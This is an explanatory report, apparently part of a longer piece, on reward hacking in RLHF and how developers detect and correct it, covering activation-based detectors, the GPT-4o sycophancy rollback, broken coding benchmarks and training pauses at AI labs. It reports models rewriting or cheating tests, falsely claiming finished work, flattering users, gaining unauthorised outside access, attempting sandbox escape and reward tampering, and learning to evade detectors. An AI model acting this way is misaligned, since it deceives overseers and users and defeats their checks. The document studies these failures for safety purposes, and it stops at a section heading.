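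One detection method gave a randomly chosen exploit a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary output 86% to 91% of the time across three kinds of exploit, where guessing would give 50%. The proxy score and simple rules such as length managed 58% to 79%. But the method works only after training has finished, and it needs about 100 to 500 known examples of the exploit. It is therefore better suited to diagnosing a familiar problem than to warning of a new one.

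Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, built a detector that works while a model is still writing. They fine-tuned three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on either ordinary answers or examples of exploits, and trained simple classifiers to tell the resulting hidden states apart. They tested the detector on models fine-tuned on mixtures of the two. Its F1 score, which combines the share of exploits found with the share of alarms that are correct, ranged from 0.76 to 0.95. GPT-4o provided the labels for this test, so the scores measure agreement with another model. The tested models had also learned their exploits from examples, whereas a policy in RLHF discovers its own.

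Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, studied exploits that emerged during reinforcement learning. They gave two small language models programming problems and let them edit the tests that checked their solutions. To build a detector, they wrote pairs of sentences on subjects other than programming, one describing taking a shortcut and the other describing doing the task properly. They used the average difference between the hidden states for the two kinds of sentence as a "shortcut" direction. Outputs in which a model had rewritten the tests scored higher along this direction than other outputs 97 per cent of the time. Directions for wordiness, formality and coding style did little better than chance.

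The runs also showed that reward hacking can stop and then resume. In about the first ten steps, the models tried to rewrite the tests, but most attempts failed because their solutions could not pass the new tests either. The models then went back to solving the tasks honestly until about step 25, when they began replacing the tests with code that always passed. Developers who had stopped monitoring before then would have missed the successful exploit.

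Detectors may need regular refitting as the policy changes. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) found that the hidden states of overoptimized answers were clearly different from those of normal answers, but also that the same answer produced different hidden states at different stages of training. However, training barely changed Wu and Tang's shortcut direction, so some signals may last much longer than others.

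False alarms are a problem when exploits are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of exploits and wrongly flags 10 per cent of ordinary outputs. If 0.1 per cent of 10,000 outputs contain an exploit, the detector flags nine real cases and 999 false ones. It can still help developers decide what to check, because a sample of 100 flagged outputs has about a 59 per cent chance of containing an exploit, compared with 10 per cent for 100 outputs chosen at random.

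### When the alarm becomes part of the reward

Developers with a good detector may want to penalize the policy whenever the detector gives a high reading. The policy can then lower the penalty if it stops exploiting the reward model or exploits it in a way the detector misses, and training reinforces either change. The detector has become another proxy, so a low reading no longer shows that the exploitation has stopped. Wang and colleagues describe this as an adversarial tension in any monitoring during reinforcement learning.

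A penalty can still reduce the exploit. Wu and Tang lowered the reward for outputs with above-average shortcut scores, and the share of outputs that rewrote the tests fell from 99.9 to 24.9 per cent in one model and from 78.9 to 15.1 in the other. They could tell that this improvement was real because they could see directly whether a model had edited the tests. They gave no bonus for below-average scores because a policy might learn to suppress its shortcut score. If the exploit were harder to see, developers would need fresh judgments to tell whether the policy had improved or the detector had stopped working.

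A test for reward model failure is more reliable when developers keep it separate from training. They might penalize the policy with one detector and monitor it with another, or use some trusted judgments to update the reward model and save the rest for testing. The test should not be too similar to what is used in training. Eisenstein and colleagues found that an evaluator trained on the same preference data as the reward models detected less overoptimization than a separate language model that had not seen those data. Even a separate test becomes less reliable if developers keep discarding policies that fail it, because this selects for policies whose problems it misses. Anthropic acknowledged this problem with repeated audits.

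If developers use a detector only to choose outputs for human review, it comes under less optimization pressure, because the policy learns from the evaluators' verdicts. But exploits that the detector misses will rarely reach an evaluator, so evaluators also need to keep judging a random sample of outputs.

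## How long do corrections take, and what does the delay cost?

After an alarm, the policy may keep exploiting the fault in the proxy while developers diagnose and fix it. Correction lag is the time from the first use of an exploit until a repaired proxy is in use, and it has four parts. Discovery lasts until somebody notices the bad outputs. Diagnosis lasts until developers know what in the proxy rewards those outputs. During repair, they change the proxy and check that the change works. In redeployment, they put the corrected version into use in training or in a product.

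### A simple model of the cost

Some invented figures illustrate how these delays add up. Suppose an exploit starts in 0.1 per cent of a policy's outputs and doubles every 10 training steps. After t steps, its share of the outputs is

0.1% × 2^(t/10)

The developers notice the exploit when it appears in 5 per cent of outputs, after about 56 steps. If training continues while they spend another 20 steps getting a repair working, the share doubles twice, to 20 per cent. If the repair takes only 10 steps, the share reaches 10 per cent. If the developers pause training as soon as they notice the exploit, the share stays at 5 per cent.

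| After discovery | Share of outputs when the repair takes effect | Exploited outputs so far, at 1,000 outputs per step |
|---|---|---|
| Training pauses | 5% | about 700 |
| Repair takes 10 steps | 10% | about 1,400 |
| Repair takes 20 steps | 20% | about 2,900 |

With the 20-step repair, three quarters of the exploited outputs appear after the developers already know about the exploit.

In Christiano's low-stakes bound, doubling the latency k only doubles the limit on the total loss. In this example, the exploit's share doubles every 10 steps, so if the repair took 40 steps, the exploit would be in 80 per cent of outputs by then. Real exploits need not spread so regularly. Growth has to slow as the share approaches 100 per cent, and the models that Wu and Tang trained stopped using one exploit for a while and then resumed it.

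In this example, noticing the exploit earlier helps more than pausing does. If the developers caught it at 1 per cent of outputs and kept training through a 20-step repair, it would reach only 4 per cent. But evaluators would have to judge about five times as many random outputs to have the same chance of seeing the exploit at 1 per cent as at 5 per cent.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within five days because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

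The fault came partly from an attempt to improve the proxy. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and this update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. These ratings provide the fresh judgments of current outputs that a refresh depends on, but they can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

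Before the release, some of the experts who tried the model by hand said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, although they did not name sycophancy and some were more worried about its tone and style. Automated tests looked good, but none of the ones OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model, so OpenAI released it. The trial was a poor check on the new reward signal because both relied on what users liked at the time.

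The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early reactions for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Discovery therefore took about three days from the start of the release, though the fault was already present when the testers had doubts. Redeployment was quick because an earlier version was ready to use. But neither emergency measure repaired the proxy. The prompt change gave the faulty policy new instructions, and the rollback replaced it with an older policy. OpenAI said in a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and was revising how it collected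 and used feedback to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Neither account gives a completion date for that work, so the five days measure how long OpenAI took to contain the problem, not the whole correction lag. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI also began adding measures of sycophancy to its release checks and committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or unreliable behaviour, even when user trials look good. It planned to give hands-on testing more weight and, for some updates, to let volunteers try the model first. These changes should help OpenAI find similar faults sooner, though it conceded that its tests would not catch everything and would sometimes lag behind what it learns from actual use.

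### A coding benchmark and its replacements

Faults in a proxy can last much longer when they do not annoy users. SWE-bench, released in 2023, is a set of problems taken from open-source software projects. A model reads a bug report or feature request and changes the code, and hidden tests check whether the change works. Passing the tests is a proxy for being able to do a software engineer's work. Developers quote the results when they release a model, and OpenAI has also used them to track capabilities that might become dangerous.

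The original SWE-bench tests rejected some correct solutions, and many problem descriptions were too vague. OpenAI therefore had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems, and in August 2024 it published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified.

Scores on the new set rose quickly at first, then slowed, rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models, OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its models, o3, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious faults in 59.4 per cent of them. In 35.5 per cent, the tests required details of the code that the description had not specified, such as the name of a new function. In another 18.8 per cent, they checked for features that the description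 did not mention.

OpenAI chose problems that models tended to fail, so this rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. But it still amounts to about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the 500. If no model could solve those, the highest possible score would be about 84 per cent, only three points above the best result at the time.

Models could pass some of the faulty tests, though, because they had been trained on the answers. The problems and their solutions are public, and every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce parts of some of them from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a parameter that the description did not call for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the software's later release notes. So a higher score could reflect more exposure to the benchmark instead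 of greater skill.

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026, 18 months after publishing it. The overly strict tests came from the original set, so they had lasted more than two years and remained after the engineers' first review. Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own evaluations of models, also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. By July, five months later, it had audited that one too and withdrawn the recommendation. Success rates on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of the tasks that an automatic filter had flagged. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 27.4 per cent of all the tasks broken, and software engineers judged 34.1 per cent broken.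 OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent were broken. If so, a model that scores 80.3 per cent must have passed some broken tasks, which is possible partly because some of their tests check too little and accept incomplete work.

Overly strict tests turned up in all three benchmarks. OpenAI's explanation is that programmers write tests to check one particular change after a long discussion, so the tests fit that change better than they fit other good solutions. Reviewing the problems removed some bad tests, but a new benchmark drawn from the same kind of material brought in more. OpenAI now hopes that experienced developers will write benchmarks for testing models.

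### Automating the repair

Developers might be able to make repairs in hours instead of weeks if AI systems could design and test them. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported an attempt to do this for ten known failures, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking. Chen and Kirchner were at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and Wen was at the University of California, Berkeley.

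The automated researchers were agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. For each failure, five of them worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method and wait for a monitoring model to approve the code. It then trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks. The agents could read each other's results before trying again. Chen and colleagues disqualified any method that significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

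Each method's score was the share it closed of the gap between the original model and a perfect result. The best methods closed from 26 per cent of the gap for sycophancy to 96 per cent for reward hacking. For all ten failures, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' score was the best of about 150 noisy attempts, so it partly reflects luck.

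In another experiment, closer to industrial practice, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the somewhat more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet closed 65 per cent of the gap on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. But Sonnet had been optimizing for that audit, so the 65 per cent may overstate the improvement.

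The agents' benchmarks are proxies too, and some agents exploited them. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, but a few imitated the benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan. None of these attempts became a reported method.

This work speeds up only part of a correction. The agents need a benchmark, so somebody must already have discovered the failure and found a way to measure it. They also retrain the policy without repairing the reward that led to the exploit. If that reward is still in use, further training could bring the exploit back. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

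### Pausing while the repair is under way

A pause stops the policy from moving further while developers work on a repair, but it does not make the repair quicker. A pause helps less with a model that people are already using, because they keep encountering the exploit until the developers withdraw or replace that version.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several kinds of interruption that the company used that year, which concerned its reinforcement learning environments. An environment combines a task with a way of scoring it, so an environment that scores its task badly is a faulty proxy.

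In February, Anthropic noticed that a model in training, Mythos Preview, was addressing notes to a "reviewer" even in tasks that had never mentioned one. The model was also adding more and more disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic changed the environments and resumed training from an earlier version that had not learned these habits. A participant in the FAR.AI discussion had recommended this kind of rollback. Anthropic lost only three days of training because it had noticed the problem early.

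By spring, the company was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month while it rebuilt its review process. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use for faults such as exploitable rewards and broken tasks, and reinstated them only after repair. Even so, human reviewers mistook some of the automatic warnings for false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

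Anthropic also tested the effects of such faults by deliberately training a model on 80 environments that were open to reward hacking. In simulations, the model then tried to break out of its restricted environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training and the public models that Anthropic tested misbehaved less. If a correction takes a long time, the policy may therefore go beyond repeating one exploit and learn a general willingness to cause harm for a high score.

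After its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during evaluations, Anthropic paused higher-risk environments for several weeks in the summer. Most training had resumed by the end of August, though some environments were still waiting for manual review or better monitoring.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a larger pause. The company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence suggested that its forthcoming model Astra might be capable of severe cyberattacks. It used the time to isolate its research systems better and extend its monitoring. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff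 should stop the activity if they cannot rule out a real violation within another 30 minutes. The monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computation it covers, and OpenAI acknowledged great cost and delays to its research.

OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a test in which models could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a difficult task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56 per cent of cases, while Astra never did. The two models differ in many ways, and OpenAI credits several long-running projects for the improvement, so the result does not show that the pause worked.

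On 20 September, 23 days after the restart, OpenAI paused training again because a research model had used a configuration error to reach the internet. It resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, teams of agents tried to escape from the research systems and found previously unknown weaknesses, which OpenAI repaired. Two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses in an earlier review but had not verified OpenAI's fixes for them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

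OpenAI's pauses provide more evidence about containing a model than about correcting a proxy, because most of the repairs were to security and monitoring. But they show that developers can resume after a pause without having found every fault.

Competition makes pauses harder to sustain, and a pause by one company holds back only that company's policies. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a promise to stop training powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic had just insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed its own partial pauses and called for a verifiable way to coordinate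 the industry's pace of development.

### Does faster development lengthen the lag?

Goodhart divergence depends on how much optimization happens before a repair, so training steps measure the lag better than days do. Suppose training runs twice as many steps an hour. If a repair still takes the same number of hours, a 10-step repair becomes a 20-step one, and the exploit in the simple model reaches 20 per cent of outputs instead of 10. The exploit stays at 10 per cent if repairs also become twice as fast.

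Anthropic's difficulties in the spring support the view that repairs fall behind. It had automated much of its checking, but people still had to decide how to handle each warning, and new environments arrived faster than those people could deal with the faults.

Discovery can take even longer. In August 2026, Anthropic found that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during an evaluation in January. A search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed the incident, and staff came across the relevant records only while preparing material for an outside review. By then the model was old, and Anthropic had considerably changed its mix of training environments. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not indicated misbehaviour this serious. In simulations of a similar incident, newer models took harmful actions less often, but still often enough to concern Anthropic. The company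 says that reward hacking becomes harder to monitor and reduce as models advance.

Better models also help developers find faults. OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified after 18 months and for SWE-bench Pro after five, and it says that current models make flaws in benchmarks easier to detect. The comparison exaggerates the speed of the second audit, because OpenAI already knew what kinds of fault to look for and the five months are counted from when it recommended the benchmark, not from the benchmark's release. After discovering the January incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged, far more than people could have read.

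Automation has so far helped most with failures that developers can already describe. Chen and colleagues expect other failures to appear only when an agent works for days, which would make each repair slow to test. They warn that alignment may then improve more slowly than capabilities, because feedback on capabilities is easier to get. They propose a tool that turns a few examples of a new failure into a reliable test, which would shorten the time between discovery and repair.

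A developer could measure the trend in its own systems by recording the training steps at which each exploit first appeared and its repair took effect, then comparing successive models. The record would leave out any exploit its evaluators failed to recognise.

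## Can exploits survive because evaluators cannot detect them?

Honest, careful evaluators can miss a fault even when nobody is influencing their judgment. They may have three minutes for an answer that takes an hour to check, or they may not know enough to see the fault. Correction depends on somebody recognising bad outputs, so an exploit that evaluators can't recognise stays in the policy. Repeated correction also removes the most recognisable exploits first, so the ones that remain are harder to recognise.

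### What repeated correction leaves behind

Suppose a policy has 100 exploits. In each round of correction, evaluators have a 90 per cent chance of catching each of the 80 easy ones and a 5 per cent chance of catching each of the 20 hard ones. Developers completely remove every exploit that the evaluators catch. On average, the numbers then fall as follows:

| Round | Caught in the round | Easy exploits left | Hard exploits left | Total left |
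|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| 1 | 73 | 8 | 19 | 27 |
| 2 | 8.2 | 0.8 | 18.1 | 18.9 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 17.1 | 17.2 |

Three rounds remove more than four fifths of the exploits, but nearly all of the 17 that remain are hard to detect. Halving that number would take about 14 more rounds.

The evaluators' reports overstate progress, and developers who relied on them would think they had almost finished. Evaluators catch 73 exploits in the first round and fewer than two in the third, a drop of 98 per cent, but the total number of exploits falls by only 83 per cent.

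The example also assumes, optimistically, that each hard exploit has a new 5 per cent chance of being discovered in every round. If none of the evaluators has the knowledge to recognise an exploit, they will miss it every time, and all 20 hard exploits could survive indefinitely.

The harm from the surviving exploits depends on how often the policy uses them. If each exploit appears in 0.1 per cent of outputs and no output contains more than one, exploits affect 10 per cent of outputs at the start and 1.7 per cent after three rounds. But training still rewards a higher proxy score, and the policy has lost 83 other ways to raise it. If it starts using the survivors six times as often, about 10 per cent of outputs will contain an exploit again, but evaluators will recognise hardly any of those exploits.

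If evaluators missed an exploit only because it was rare, heavier use can expose it, since random samples will then include it more often. Heavier use helps much less if evaluators have already been looking at examples without seeing anything wrong. A statistical alarm might still show that the policy's outputs had changed, but somebody would have to judge whether the change was bad.

There is some evidence that policies shift this way. Wang and colleagues describe research in which strong models trained by weaker supervisors could appear to behave well on qualities their supervisors judged reliably while getting worse on those the supervisors could not follow.

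### An experiment with human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's errors harder for people to spot, using two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, 34 on average.

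The researchers trained models with seven billion parameters. For reading, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they rewarded the models for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark, because evaluators in a pilot study had usually written two or three simple tests.

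Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more money for correct judgments.

| Task and training reward | Judgments that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, before and after RLHF |
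|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. In the first reading experiment, evaluators did worse than chance.

The outputs became harder to judge after RLHF, although the evaluators were no less careful. They used the full three minutes for reading both before and after, and they spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. Models had invented evidence before RLHF too, but it was sometimes nonsensical, and afterwards it was more convincing. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and some incorrect programs passed all of them.

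The experiment had only one round of training, but the results suggest that refreshing the reward model would not have corrected the problem. With the general reward model, evaluators accepted 70 per cent of wrong answers after RLHF, so a new reward model trained on those judgments would have learned to rate most of the wrong answers as good. More evaluators would not necessarily help. If each one independently has a 70 per cent chance of accepting a wrong answer, a majority of three will accept it 78 per cent of the time.

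### A dispute about the setup

In 2025, researchers who had planned to build on this experiment examined its code and concluded that the setup was unrealistic. In the reading task, the reward models never saw the passage, so they could not tell which answer was right. The policy saw only the start of the passage during training, and the critics estimated that 86 to 89 per cent of these shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. Under these conditions, the policy could learn to give convincing answers far more easily than correct ones.

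The critics repeated the version with general preferences, using a newer model that could take in the whole passage. They gave the full text to both the policy and the reward model, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50 in the original experiment. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

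They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain with the other two rewards. They found that about a third of the programming problem descriptions had been cut short. They accepted that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but doubted that this experiment showed how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF.

The original researchers replied that they had withheld the passage on purpose, to represent evaluators who have no time to check a long source. They added that many developers also shorten long texts in training, and that they had never rewarded deception of human evaluators. The critics pointed out that the paper does not mention these choices.

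The two sets of results are compatible. Training produced more persuasive errors when neither the policy nor the reward model had the evidence, and more correct answers when both had it. Wen and colleagues similarly found that models trained on true correctness misled people far less often. The study's error rates are therefore best read as showing what can happen when the reward can't distinguish right from wrong, and they come from models much weaker than today's.

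### Why errors collect where reviewers are weakest

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, applies the selection argument to AI research. Some developers hope AI agents will do more and more of the work of making their successors safe, including the research behind each decision to deploy one. The paper argues that this could lead people to trust a dangerous system even if no agent tries to sabotage the work.

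Correction is difficult for tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people systematically misjudge. One example is deciding what an experiment on a small, deliberately flawed model implies about a much larger one. Training on human approval teaches agents to avoid mistakes that reviewers notice, so the mistakes that remain are mostly ones that reviewers overlook. Human researchers want approval too, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that training optimizes agents for it more strongly.

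Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. For instance, an agent might give a test file a name from which the model can infer that it is being tested. Agents can also produce far more research than people, which leaves reviewers less time for each result.

This argument is mainly about future systems. Developers detected the current failures that Bowkis and colleagues cite. Given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of cases. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are fairly easy to catch now, but expect this to change as agents take on work that is harder to check.

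Even research without errors can mislead people who combine it badly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model has no hidden aims. As an invented example, suppose the chance of hidden aims is 50 per cent beforehand, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the model has none. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1 per cent. Now suppose they all depend on one assumption about how models work, and provide no evidence if it is false. If the assumption has a 10 per cent chance of being false, the chance of hidden aims is about 5 per cent, some fifty times higher.

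Rounds of correction can be correlated in the same way. If the same evaluators check a policy ten times with the same methods and find nothing, the later checks add little to the first, because any exploit they could not recognise in the first round would also escape them in the other nine.

Bowkis and colleagues consider continued training on deployment data a promising way to maintain a system's performance when conditions change. But this requires evaluators who can tell good performance from bad. Experiments eventually forced physicists to give up the aether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't count on a similar correction, because a mistaken safety assessment could lead to a catastrophe before anyone discovers the mistake.

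### Can correction make things worse?

The selection argument implies that correction leaves some exploits in place. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, John Wentworth makes the stronger claim that RLHF damages the process of finding and fixing faults. He compares RLHF to a software company that pays its developers to reduce the number of error messages on a manager's dashboard. The developers fix some faults, but they also stop the software from reporting others. The dashboard looks better without any improvement in the customers' experience, and the manager no longer knows what needs fixing.

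Wentworth notes that a system can learn an exploit its evaluators can't detect without being especially capable or intending to deceive them. In one early experiment, people judged whether a simulated hand had grasped a ball, and the system learned to hold the hand in front of the ball so that it only appeared to have grasped it.

He also worries about faults that nobody thinks to look for. In his example, someone asks an AI system to design a cheap fusion generator for home use. The design works, and the owner shares it with the world without asking whether it could be turned into a bomb. Testing how well the generator produces power would not have prompted the owner to ask.

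A commenter objected that Wentworth treats correction as something that either works or fails. The commenter argued that RLHF solves some problems and hides others, so it might still make the difference between an acceptable outcome and a disaster. Wentworth answered that companies will fix easily visible problems anyway because their customers complain, so safety researchers add nothing by working on those.

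That answer is about how researchers should spend their time. The worked example still supports the commenter's claim that correction helps, since the policy has far fewer exploits after three rounds than before. Wentworth's concern matters most if the removed exploits would have served as a warning. If a policy obviously cheats in small ways, developers have a reason to distrust it in large ones, and they lose that reason once they have trained away all the cheating they can see. Wentworth thinks this kind of trial and error is almost certain to fail for human-level AI, but he bases that partly on a separate claim, that people have no adequate measure of what they ultimately want.

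### Giving evaluators more help

Developers can try to raise the evaluators' chance of catching the hard exploits. In the worked example, if AI assistance raised that chance from 5 to 30 per cent per round, about seven exploits would remain after three rounds instead of 17. This works only if the assistant detects exploits that people miss.

Some recent results are encouraging. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, AI agents working with a researcher found about four fifths as many broken tasks as engineers did, although the totals don't show whether they found the same ones. Wang and colleagues report a study in which a monitor that read a model's written reasoning caught more reward hacking than one that saw only its actions, and in which weaker models could sometimes monitor stronger ones. But they cite evidence that models' written reasoning often omits hints they used.

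An assistant's warning is also useful only if people believe it, and Anthropic's reviewers dismissed some correct ones.

Other methods divide a difficult judgment into smaller ones. In a debate, for example, two models argue until they reach a point of disagreement that a person can check. Bowkis and colleagues think this helps as long as each smaller judgment is easier than the original, but they consider it an open question whether that holds for alignment research. They also object that existing methods cannot combine the smaller judgments well when their uncertainties are correlated.

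A more general reply is that judging is easier than producing. Most people can check a completed sudoku faster than they can solve one. If this is true of most work, evaluators with enough time and the right information could supervise a policy more capable than they are.

The reading experiment gives this reply some support. Once the reward model could see the passage, training against it made the policy more accurate. In the programming task, evaluators could also have caught more errors with more tests. They missed errors partly because they had limited time, and developers can pay for more evaluation time.

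Some work is hard to judge even with plenty of time. Bowkis and colleagues cite 2025 research on mathematical proofs that were compelling but false. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord watching an enemy make gunpowder. One adviser says the powder will explode, and another says the enemy is performing a ceremony that lets him see distant places. The lord can't tell which adviser is right without learning a great deal of chemistry or trying it himself.

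Judging ordinary answers well may not be enough to detect exploits either. Wang and colleagues describe research on reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a score. These were consistently more accurate in validation than models that scored immediately, but the advantage shrank and often reversed when researchers trained policies against the models.

### Waiting for the outcome

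A fault that evaluators miss may show up later. A program that passes a reviewer's simple tests can fail when a customer runs it on a large file, and the developers can then use that failure as feedback. Judging the program is easier at this point because the evaluator no longer has to predict how it will behave.

Detection times varied widely in the 2025 and 2026 cases. Users exposed GPT-4o's sycophancy within days, while Anthropic took about seven months to discover the unauthorised access of January 2026. In each case the policy had already acted by the time the problem was found, so this reply, like Christiano's argument, depends on the harm being reversible.

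Some harms take a long time to appear. Wentworth's example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but damaged people's health over decades. A laboratory test would have had to run for just as long, and on a large scale, to reveal the full effect. Longer delays also make it harder to work out which output caused the harm.

*RLHS* (2025) proposes showing evaluators simulated consequences before they give feedback in RLHF, so that they would not have to wait for the real ones. With any such method, evaluators can learn only about the consequences that the simulation includes. For example, a simulation of the first month of leaded petrol would have shown satisfied drivers but not the long-term harm from lead exposure.

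### Keeping some measures out of training

Developers can also reserve some measures for auditing and never train on them. Penalizing visible signs of misconduct during training can remove the signs while the misconduct continues. A policy has no direct incentive to do well on a measure that has not influenced its training, so a good result on that measure is more informative.

How much more informative the audit is depends on how well it separates sound models from faulty ones and on how common sound models are. Suppose half of all candidate models are sound, and a sound model is ten times as likely to pass the audit as a faulty one. About 91 per cent of the models that pass will be sound. If only 1 per cent of candidates are sound and they are just twice as likely to pass, only about 2 per cent of the models that pass will be sound. A reserved measure is therefore most useful when ordinary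 training already produces sound models fairly often.

In 2026, the best of Chen and colleagues' automated repairs also improved results on benchmarks that the agents had never seen, which suggests that the agents had done more than learn to satisfy the tests they were using. OpenAI's user trial of GPT-4o was not independent of the training signal in this way, and it did not reveal the fault.

Developers who reserve a measure give up whatever the policy could have learned from it. In a forum debate about this choice, some participants argued that developers could train against a detector and look for a better one if the policy learned to evade it. An opponent replied that developers would mostly be unable to tell whether they had removed the problem or only the signal. One participant suggested testing this by taking several methods of detecting a known misbehaviour, training against one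 of them, and measuring how far the behaviour fell and how much worse the other methods became at catching what was left.

Developers need cases where they already know the answer to measure how much their evaluators miss. Bowkis and colleagues propose having one team prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, with AI assistance, tries to find them. If the second team found only one in twenty of the subtler errors, developers would know that a fall in reported exploits does not prove that few are left.

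Faults that researchers plant in a model may be easier to detect than those that arise unintentionally in training. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that reads a model's internal states. An earlier version had almost perfectly identified the flawed programs of a model deliberately trained to write them, but on the incorrect programs of a model trained with RLHF, the detector did little better than chance.

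## Can human feedback itself become the target of optimization?

A policy can also raise its score by changing how its work is judged instead of the work itself. The feedback channel is everything between a system's behaviour and the recorded judgment of it, including the evaluators, their interface, the scorer and the stored data. An evaluator missing a fault does not change this channel. When the policy influences the channel, it also influences the developers' corrections.

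A chatbot that gives financial advice and learns from its customers' ratings might persuade a customer that a risky plan is sound, so that a bad answer gets a good rating. Over several months, it might lead customers to prefer quick trading tips and rate careful advice lower. It might also drive cautious customers away, so that the remaining ratings come from people who enjoy the tips. If it can run software, it might tamper with the program that calculates its score or with the stored ratings.

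Training reinforces whatever earns a high score, so a model can come to optimize for human feedback without anyone planning it. Users' ratings helped make GPT-4o sycophantic in this way.

### Why more feedback does not remove the bias

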